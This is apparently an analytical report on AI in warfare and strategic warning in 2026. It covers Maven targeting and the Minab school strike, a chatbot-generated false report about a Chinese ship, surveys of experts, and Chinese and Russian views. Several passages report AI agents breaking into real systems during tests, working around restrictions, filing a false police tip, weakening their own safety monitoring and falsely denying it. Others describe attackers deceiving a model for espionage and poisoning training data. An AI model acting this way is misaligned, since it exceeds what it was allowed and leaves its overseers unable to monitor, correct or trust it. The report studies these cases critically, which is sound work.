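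Training the largest models leaves physical signs. If each advanced chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as a town. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and the research group Epoch AI already uses such pictures to estimate the power of known data centres. Large orders for chips are another sign. Analysts can't tell from any of these signs what the computers are doing, since a commercial chatbot needs the same equipment.

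Researchers may also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that a bomb project was probably under way. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, similarly describes the country to watch as "the one that goes quiet". Silence is better evidence from a laboratory that used to publish than from one that never did, because it shows a change in behaviour. It could still be a false alarm, as companies often stop publishing to protect a product.

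These methods are much less effective when a state already has a capable model and only wants to use it. A thousand chips would need 1.4 megawatts at the same rate, which an ordinary industrial site could supply. The state could use them to search for a codebreaking method or a software flaw without building anything new. Pruet and colleagues think a discovery in a small data centre could be essentially impossible to see from outside. Satellites probably would not reveal it, though a spy or an intercepted message might.

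Generous and colleagues suggest that rivals may soon generate and evaluate tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs each week. They propose that the national laboratories run the same kind of search. This would show American officials some of what a rival could find, and they could begin to fix a weakness without knowing whether anyone else had found it. If the search found nothing, however, a rival with different models or more computing power might still have found something.

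## Wartime use and real incidents

The first large body of evidence on how soldiers use AI models under the time pressure of war comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In the same year, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, AI agents broke into real computer systems, and hostile states used AI for spying.

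### From drone video to target lists

The Maven Smart System, which American commands use to plan strikes, grew out of a Pentagon programme of the 2010s. Defense One (2026) recounts that Google designed the original to help analysts review huge amounts of video but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over. By the start of the war, Anthropic's language model Claude was one component of a much larger system. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a direction of attack and suitable munitions.

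Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to a book on Maven, the programme has since helped produce 5,000 targets in a single day.

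Maven's user base has also grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses that rate to estimate a more recent total of roughly 80,000. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, but that was in exercises, so nearly all the evidence from combat is American.

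These figures measure output, not accuracy. Officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike. If an officer spends half an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, or 63 officers each working one eight-hour shift, and 5,000 targets require more than 300 officers. An armed force can do much of this checking in peacetime, because many targets are fixed sites that have been in its files for years, but the checks may be out of date if a site has changed since it was last reviewed.

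### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are as high as 175. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

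The error began long before anyone used AI. American records listed the site as a military facility, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

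Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources for the view in its title. Later in the year, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account). CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report that also relays American press coverage, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

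The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People left the wrong label in the database, software carried it onto a list, and other people assumed the software had checked it. This differs slightly from ordinary automation bias, because the staff were relying on Maven for a task it apparently did not perform. Speed may have made matters worse. Preparing the lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, which left fewer chances for someone to look at a recent picture of the site.

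The same strike would quite possibly have happened without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Several of the failures at Minab also had little to do with software. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Vetting, an extra check on the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine, and it remains unclear whether anyone asked for it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to work in targeting.

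Minab is the best-documented case of a wrong target linked to AI, but the evidence for that link still comes from anonymous officials. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings or said when it would. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. That is probably true, but a person who approves a target based on the same outdated record adds little protection.

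Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Some users had thought it could already do roughly this in February. It still cannot correct the official database, so anyone who takes a target from the database without using Maven could repeat the same mistake.

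### The false report on a Chinese ship

The second case involves a false claim that AI itself appears to have produced. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed it on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The whole account rests on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. The table follows the summary of events in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*; the right-hand column is interpretation.

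| Step | What happened | The failure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest | The analyst put a question of fact to a tool known to make things up |
| Inference | The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear components | The identification was wrong |
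| Acceptance | The analyst adopted the finding | The analyst did not catch the error in the original evidence |
| Formatting | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report | The familiar format hid how the claim had arisen |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military | No single standard required anyone to verify AI-generated information |
| Action | Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board | Preparations ran ahead of verification |
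| Check | Officials examined the underlying intelligence and halted the operation | The check worked, but it came last |

The formatting step probably did the most damage. Analysts have always drawn wrong conclusions, but a hasty guess used to look like one, and turning it into a finished report took effort and usually involved colleagues. Here the same kind of tool that made the mistake also removed the signs of haste. A simple remedy would be to mark every passage a model wrote and attach the evidence for it. But people often reject correct advice from an AI, as Kahn and colleagues found, so some officers might ignore a labelled report that was right.

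The operation was stopped because someone went back to the original intelligence, as Petrov had looked for evidence beyond the satellites. There was time to do so because a boarding party needs hours to prepare, whereas the Patriot crews had no such delay. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to turn intelligence into action faster, which would leave officials less time to find an error like this one. If every boarding requires such a check, the safeguards worked, though dangerously late, but the United States was lucky if the check happened only because one officer was curious.

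One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". A forced boarding would have been dangerous, but war was not the only likely outcome. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the *Yinhe* entered port for an agreed inspection, and the United States was not then at war with Iran. The case also shows that intelligence about a ship's cargo can be wrong without AI being involved.

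The evidence for the 2026 case is thin in places. In the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four sources described armed personnel preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false", and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the command concerned did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN published the story six days before the Chinese president was due in Washington for talks expected to cover AI, so the sources may have had political motives, although that would not make them wrong.

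The Straits Times's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and many other outlets carried the story, but all of them took it from CNN, so their coverage does not independently confirm it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* changed the story by crediting the analyst, rather than officials, with finding the error. A few days later, three Democratic senators asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both this case and Minab. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), attributes the ship report to "potential AI-hallucination", but it also relies on press reports.

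### Break-ins by AI agents

In the ship case, a person asked the question and sent out the answer. During 2026, AI agents also took harmful actions nobody had requested. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

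Anthropic put only part of the blame on the configuration error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

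OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The case with the largest political effect happened in June, when an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

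On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions, this time on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

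Delays of two or three months matter more to a defence ministry than these modest effects suggest. Suppose an American company's AI agent enters the supply system of China's armed forces during a confrontation over Taiwan, without the company intending it. Chinese investigators would find an intrusion from American computers and would have good reason to suspect the American military. The company might clear this up within a day if it knew what had happened, but in several of these cases the owner found out late or was slow to tell anyone. During such a delay, China would have to choose whether to retaliate or cooperate without knowing who was responsible, like the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

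### Whether the agents are actors

The incidents give some support to Jim Mitre's category of "artificial entities with agency". The agents took steps that no person had chosen, and knowing what their owners wanted would not have helped a victim predict those steps. The agents also looked for ways around restrictions, which a simple malfunction, such as a fuse blowing at the wrong moment, does not involve.

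On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Of the available evidence, these cases are the hardest to explain as only a malfunction. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Weakening a monitor would make a timely shutdown less likely, although it is not the same as resisting one.

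But every agent was working on a task that people had given it. None of the public cases shows an AI pursuing an aim that outlasted its task or gathering resources for such an aim, and the companies were able to stop the activity once they noticed it. Anthropic's verdict of recklessness fits this evidence better than either extreme. Recklessness here means pursuing an assigned goal too far, with too little regard for signs of doing harm.

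Whether to call such an agent an actor should probably depend on the purpose. It makes sense when defending a network, because the agent may try things its owner never planned and may persist when a cautious human would give up. It does not make sense when assigning responsibility, because Australia could complain to OpenAI, and treating the agent as the culprit would be too lenient on the company that ran it. Deterrence also works through the owner for now, since threats have no effect on the agents seen so far but matter quite a lot to a company that wants to keep its customers. This would change if an agent permanently escaped its owner's control, which none of these cases shows.

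### Hostile use by states

States have also deliberately used AI against their rivals. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

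The spies had lied to Claude, saying that it was testing defences for a legitimate security firm. In the break-ins of 2026, testers told the models that they were in a simulation, and the testers believed this themselves. In both cases, a model attacked real systems after accepting a false description of its situation. A model that checked such descriptions more carefully might prevent some accidents and some abuse.

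Claude's mistakes also hindered the spies. Its output sometimes included passwords that did not work or labelled public information as secret, so people had to check it. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, as their results on Britain's hardest cyber range show, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to verify the story. Google reported a smaller example in the same month, in which Russian government-backed hackers had used malware against Ukraine that got its next commands from a language model while running.

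In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who was using Claude to compile data on American naval forces. Schuler reports that the actor built a system to identify and track naval positions from publicly available information. The results included identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, searches for commercial satellite images, information about military personnel, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The actor also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control equipment.

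None of the tracking data was secret. A patient team could have collected it by hand, as naval enthusiasts have long done for individual ships, so AI mainly saved labour. That saving could still be important to a country at war with a much richer one. It is less clear how useful the data would be for an attack, because a warship can switch off its transponder and a satellite picture that is hours old does not show where a moving ship is now. Schuler's account does not link the material to any attack.

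Private companies may offer similar services. The Chinese firm Jing'an says it located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft by cross-checking ship and flight data for a few days in early 2026. American officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications but were still worried by the rise of such companies. Jing'an was advertising, and it later deleted a recording it had posted, so its figures deserve little weight without outside confirmation.

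### Why incidents cannot be counted

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible. It is now much harder to argue that no officer would send armed forces after a ship based on a chatbot's claim, as a sceptic could reasonably have done before 2026. But known incidents can't show how often such failures occur, because incidents become public very unevenly.

If 1% of the Iran campaign's 13,000 strikes had hit the wrong place, there would have been 130 mistakes. The public would probably hear of the ones that killed many civilians in a place journalists and UN investigators could examine, but not of a missile that destroyed an empty warehouse. Near misses are even harder to find. The ship case became known months later because four people talked to CNN. Maven's successes are usually secret too, including any wrong targets it helped officers remove.

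AI also attracts attention, which can have the opposite effect. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed Minab as an AI incident within two weeks of the strike. Its entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary stating that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack. The summary appeared long before the leaks from the internal review. The monitor would not have listed a similar mistake by people using paper maps, and because it works from press articles, its number of entries partly reflects how much journalists write about AI.

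Public reports of hostile use are also biased towards commercial services, since a company can see only its own customers. Suppose spies run 100 campaigns with AI, 70 on downloaded models and 30 on commercial services, and the companies detect half of those 30. The public would learn of 15 campaigns, all on commercial services, and might conclude that spies rarely use downloaded models. Anthropic reported many of the public cases, which could mean that Claude is unusually popular with attackers or that Anthropic looks harder and publishes more.

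Inspectors general with the access the senators requested could learn more from a random sample of targets in Maven's records than from collecting more stories. They could compare each target with the evidence available at the time. If a sample of 300 contained no wrong targets, the true error rate would probably be under 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one wrong target in about 95% of samples that size. A matching sample from an earlier campaign would show whether targeting had become more or less accurate since commanders began to use AI.

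## What experts and governments expect

Governments depend on expert judgement to anticipate what the next generation of AI will do in a war. A sample of past strikes could show how often AI has helped to pick the wrong target, but not how future systems will behave. Researchers questioned many experts in 2026, and the American and Chinese governments have published some of their own expectations.

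### Interviews by an AI company

For the OpenAI paper of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and some experts on AI's economic effects. They quote, among others, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy; Jack Shanahan, the retired general from Project Maven; Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official; and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing.

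The interviewees feared that AI would give leaders less time to decide and make war politically easier. They also worried about cyberattacks, engineered diseases, and authoritarian governments that might use AI to manipulate their people into supporting a war. Neuberger expected enemies to find American forces from patterns in how those forces operate. Thompson thought that if AI starts making discoveries, new technology could appear in many countries at once, fast enough to change the balance of power.

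Danzig was more concerned that armed forces would fail to absorb the technology, and compared them to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have read about AI but don't yet act as if they believe it. Betts had found much the same with earlier warnings.

None of the interviewees felt able to predict how AI would turn out or claimed to know the best policy. Shanahan described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Experts are nearly as divided over how AI will affect science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down, because researchers could stay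 attached to a wrong theory if a model based on it makes good predictions. A navy would start replacing its submarines early if it expected the faster progress, but not if it expected a slowdown.

OpenAI, which sells AI, chose these interviewees and wrote up their answers. Several of them wanted the government to work closely with technology companies, which suits OpenAI. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, from the Institute for Security and Technology, worried instead that the government had too few experts of its own to check companies' claims about their products, so companies could shape policy for profit. That survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also had an interest in the subject, since it campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Both groups can be right, since a government may need the companies' knowledge and still be unable to verify it.

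### When AI might match the best experts

The same survey has the best figures on what American practitioners expect. Between April and July 2026, 111 people answered it, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of those who gave dates, 63% expected AI roughly at the level of AGI by 2032 and 80% by 2035. They expected superintelligence about five years after AGI. AI that equals the best human experts in every field would probably arrive between the two.

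Published estimates in the autumn of 2026 ranged more widely. Croxton reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, Gettel (2026) wrote that many experts expect a breakthrough by the end of the decade, but that when it will be widely used is debatable. About one in five survey respondents did not expect even AGI by 2035. For an air force that orders a new aircraft in 2026, AGI might therefore arrive before the first delivery or well into the aircraft's service life.

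The two dates in Gettel's article matter for different kinds of surprise, because codebreaking needs only a capable model, while a large drone force also depends on AI being widely used.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider it meaningful that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. But one of the forecasts they cite, from the prediction website Metaculus, is for "weakly general" AI, which is easier to achieve than AGI, so the match is looser than it seems. The respondents may also have known of such forecasts before they gave their own.

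The defence press has taken up these short timelines quickly. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, says that military experts laughed at AI futurists until recently, but that researchers and strategists now urge policymakers to take them seriously. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that federal agencies now say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. This could cause confusion, because if the term covers every chatbot, an official who reads that a rival has acquired super intelligence learns almost nothing.

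### The odds of losing control

The survey also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans…*, is based on the 87% of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more. It is accurate, but it makes the group sound more united than it was.

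Respondents probably had different events in mind. Only one in four gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050, so many must think that AI could escape control without causing one. Some may have been thinking of people gradually handing over decisions to AI, which 39% ranked among their top three threats. Others may have pictured something like the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed later that summer. Under a strict definition, those break-ins could already count as AI escaping control.

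Among respondents who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that level. This includes people who gave the same number for both, such as 5%, so the share who think the risk is too high may be smaller. Respondents were still clearly uneasy, and on balance they preferred caution to speed in developing AI.

### Official assessments and plans

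The American intelligence agencies publish a joint assessment of threats every year. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains the testimony Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave when she presented the latest assessment to the Senate in March. Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. She also said that AI would speed up cyber threats, could help design weapons, and had influenced targeting in recent wars. She called for humans to stay in control of machines that might act against American interests on their own, so an official statement of threats now includes loss of control, though only briefly.

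Gabbard testified that the intelligence agencies expect the number of missiles that threaten the American homeland to increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Her testimony includes no comparable estimate for AI, and the only date it includes for AI is China's own target. Analysts have no agreed unit for measuring a rival's AI, whereas they can assess missile forces by counting launchers and factories.

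Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the 2026 US threat assessment with earlier ones. In 2024 the agencies said AI might help chemical weapons designers and repressive governments. In 2025 they stressed China's national strategy and Russia's use of AI against drones. The 2026 edition treats AI as something that affects every other threat, much as the Australian government does. Disinformation has almost disappeared from it, although respondents to the practitioners' survey ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats, behind misuse by adversaries. Defense One links the omission to the administration's wider retreat from countering false information, which, if right, would mean the assessment partly reflects what its readers wanted to hear.

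Gabbard cited a data-extortion operation in August 2025 as an example of AI in cybercrime. The same article says the operation was run from China, but Gabbard's prepared remarks mention only "cyber actors", so the link to China needs better evidence.

The record of these assessments is mixed. The agencies warned publicly and correctly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But Casimir Yost, a former intelligence official, points out in *No End to National Security Surprises* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024) that the February 2023 assessment did not mention Hamas, which attacked Israel eight months later. Yost blames a system that spends most of its effort on urgent requests from policymakers and has made it harder for analysts to talk to outside experts. Limiting that contact is particularly damaging for AI, because most of the relevant experts work outside government.

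In its strategy, the Pentagon worries less about surprise from AI than about adopting it too slowly. In a memo to commanders on 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, promised to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's central judgement, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Nobody has measured either risk. The surveyed practitioners shared part of the Pentagon's concern, since 59% named speed of response as a main gap in American defences against AI threats. However, faster defences do not require weaker checks on the models.

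In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to study the technologies that could lead to AGI, follow rivals' progress towards it, and propose a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. The committee is the closest thing America has to an official warning system for the surprises that defence analysts fear, but it works within a department whose strategy rewards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment that troops can use, and leave open whether the new committees will do better.

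In October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could help warnings inform decisions, but it could also leave the task force judging forecasts from agencies its own leader oversees.

Among American allies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given the most direct warning, after an AI model completed the hardest cyber range. NATO's science organisation publishes long-range estimates of when new technologies will mature. According to Pruet and colleagues, it says AI might disrupt these estimates, but the uncertainty is too large to estimate by how much.

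### Chinese and Russian views

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI spreading through sensors, weapons and command as computer networks spread through armed forces a generation earlier. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that Beijing sees AI as an opportunity to disrupt American military superiority, and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of PLA procurement documents that found a lasting interest in detecting American ships and satellites.

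Chinese planners also fear being surprised themselves. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of risks from "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap with the leading armed forces. Washington expects Beijing to try to overtake it by 2030, and Beijing has worried about falling a generation behind. Each government can therefore see its own haste as defensive, which makes the kind of preventive war Fearon describes conceivable.

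Loss of control appears in Chinese sources too. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, reported that some Chinese military thinkers expect combat to become too fast for the human mind, forcing commanders to leave more decisions to machines. In 2021 Chinese diplomats told a United Nations meeting that people should keep control of weapons that use AI, and that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage from it. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee went further, listing in its AI safety framework the danger that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

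These statements are better evidence of what Chinese officials can say in public than of what the army does. A country that is behind also gives up little by urging others not to seek absolute advantage. But the 2024 framework was written for Chinese companies and regulators rather than foreign diplomats, so it probably reflects a real concern. This makes cooperation against a rogue AI, which players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a little more plausible.

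There is less good evidence about Russia. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which shows ambition but not a doctrine. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise a more concrete report from July 2026, in which The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde described a proposal to exchange Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious interest in the story, says that a Russian drone now in use has already benefited. If the exchange is real, China may be gaining a large record of how enemies behave in battle, which armies at peace usually lack.

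### Whether AI can reduce surprise

AI might also help to warn of wars, coups and similar events. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined this idea in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. As of April 2025, they had found no AI system that could reliably predict such events. Two cases they mention are encouraging. A company's software reportedly predicted the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military tool, predicted Taliban attacks. But these successes prove little without a count of false alarms.

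Experts identify two obstacles to predicting conflict and political upheaval with AI. Wars and coups are rare, and the records of them are patchy and inconsistent, so a model has little to learn from. Some events also depend on one person's decision. The Arab Spring began after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, and data on food prices could not have predicted the day he did it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore favour two more modest uses of AI. It could track many indicators of conflict at once, and it could work out the possible consequences of a shock immediately afterwards, especially in countries that intelligence services rarely watch. They propose that Britain and the United States first pool and standardise their data, then give analysts several separate models to compare, and finally build a simulation that runs thousands of times to show how conflicts might start.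 The second step looks the most useful for avoiding surprise, because analysts can investigate the points where the models disagree, whereas a single large simulation would repeat its builders' assumptions in every run.

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. This weakens the 2025 verdict, but matching experts on a set of questions does not mean that AI would warn of threats as well as they do, because somebody has to ask the model a question first. The Canadian forecasters whom Mandel and Barnes studied also did well on the questions they received.

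Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, doubts that better models will solve the problem. His *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. For 38 days in 1962, the United States did not fly spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. A system that has learned only from the past would tend to make the same mistake. Artificial training data does not help much, since it imitates the old data.

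Unlike a weather forecast, a political forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because a government that reads it may change its plans, and its rival may then do the same. Brenner also cites the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it becomes. A model can learn this paradox, but if it then raises its estimate of the odds of every reckless attack, it will produce many false alarms.

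Brenner expects even AGI to be vulnerable to surprise, because it would have quirks and biases as people do. "A machine with a point of view can be surprised," he writes. He assumes that AGI would have human emotions, which the usual definitions do not require. His conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because any forecaster has to decide which facts matter, and an enemy can exploit that decision.

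This argument is convincing against the claim that AI could predict perfectly, but weaker against the claim that it could make surprises rarer. Brenner accepts that a few more hours or days of warning would be valuable. A model could quickly list a thousand ways in which Moscow might have hidden missiles, including ones that a tired analyst would not raise with a confident superior. People would still have to choose which of them to check with a spy plane. Different models might also make different mistakes. Brenner expects rival AI systems to produce conflicting assessments, and warns that surprise would become more likely if a government's systems reached a consensus. The danger would be greater if those systems had all been trained on the same text.

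Enemies can tamper with that text. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an investigation of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the number of English-language items in the archive from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 to about 40,000. Blocking the websites later does not remove what a model has already learned. Satellite pictures have also become less trustworthy. In July 2026, Google briefly let users of Google Earth generate artificial images. Within a day, people were circulating false pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and a warning system that reads everything will take in these pictures too.

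A side with better AI could also set traps. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look attractive at first and go wrong only several moves later. If one side's AI can reliably look ten moves ahead and the other's only six, the first side can offer an opening that turns bad at the eighth move. The weaker AI would recommend taking it, and the side relying on that AI would be more surprised than if it had not used AI. Whether AI reduces surprise therefore depends partly on whose AI is better, and a country may not know that until it has been caught in a trap.

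### What agreement among experts is worth

Experts agree on some things. In the practitioners' survey, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that foreign policy experts agreed that nobody is prepared to govern AI, but disagreed about almost everything else concerning AI in 2035. Neither agreement shows that these experts can foresee what AI will do, because the one on nuclear weapons is about what ought to happen and the one on governance is mostly about the present, where experts can look at existing laws and offices.

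The studies also overlap. Shanahan gave an interview to OpenAI and co-wrote the foreword to the practitioners' survey. The survey's organisers recruited through their own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 responses. People who already thought AI was important were probably more likely to respond. RAND Europe interviewed a different group, whose concerns were mostly British, but many people in this field read the same few reports.

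A large sample of experts adds less information when they share sources. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + 0.5 × (n − 1)) independent ones. For 111 experts, that is about two. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about nine independent experts. Nobody knows the true correlation, but interviewing another hundred people from the same circle would improve the estimate very little.

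The experts also have no track record of forecasting such events, and they will not get one soon. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of losing control within ten years at 15% and another puts it at 75%, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. The first would put the chance of five safe years at about 92%, and the second at 50%. If nothing had happened by 2031, the evidence would favour the first respondent by less than two to one, so both could reasonably keep most of their opinion.

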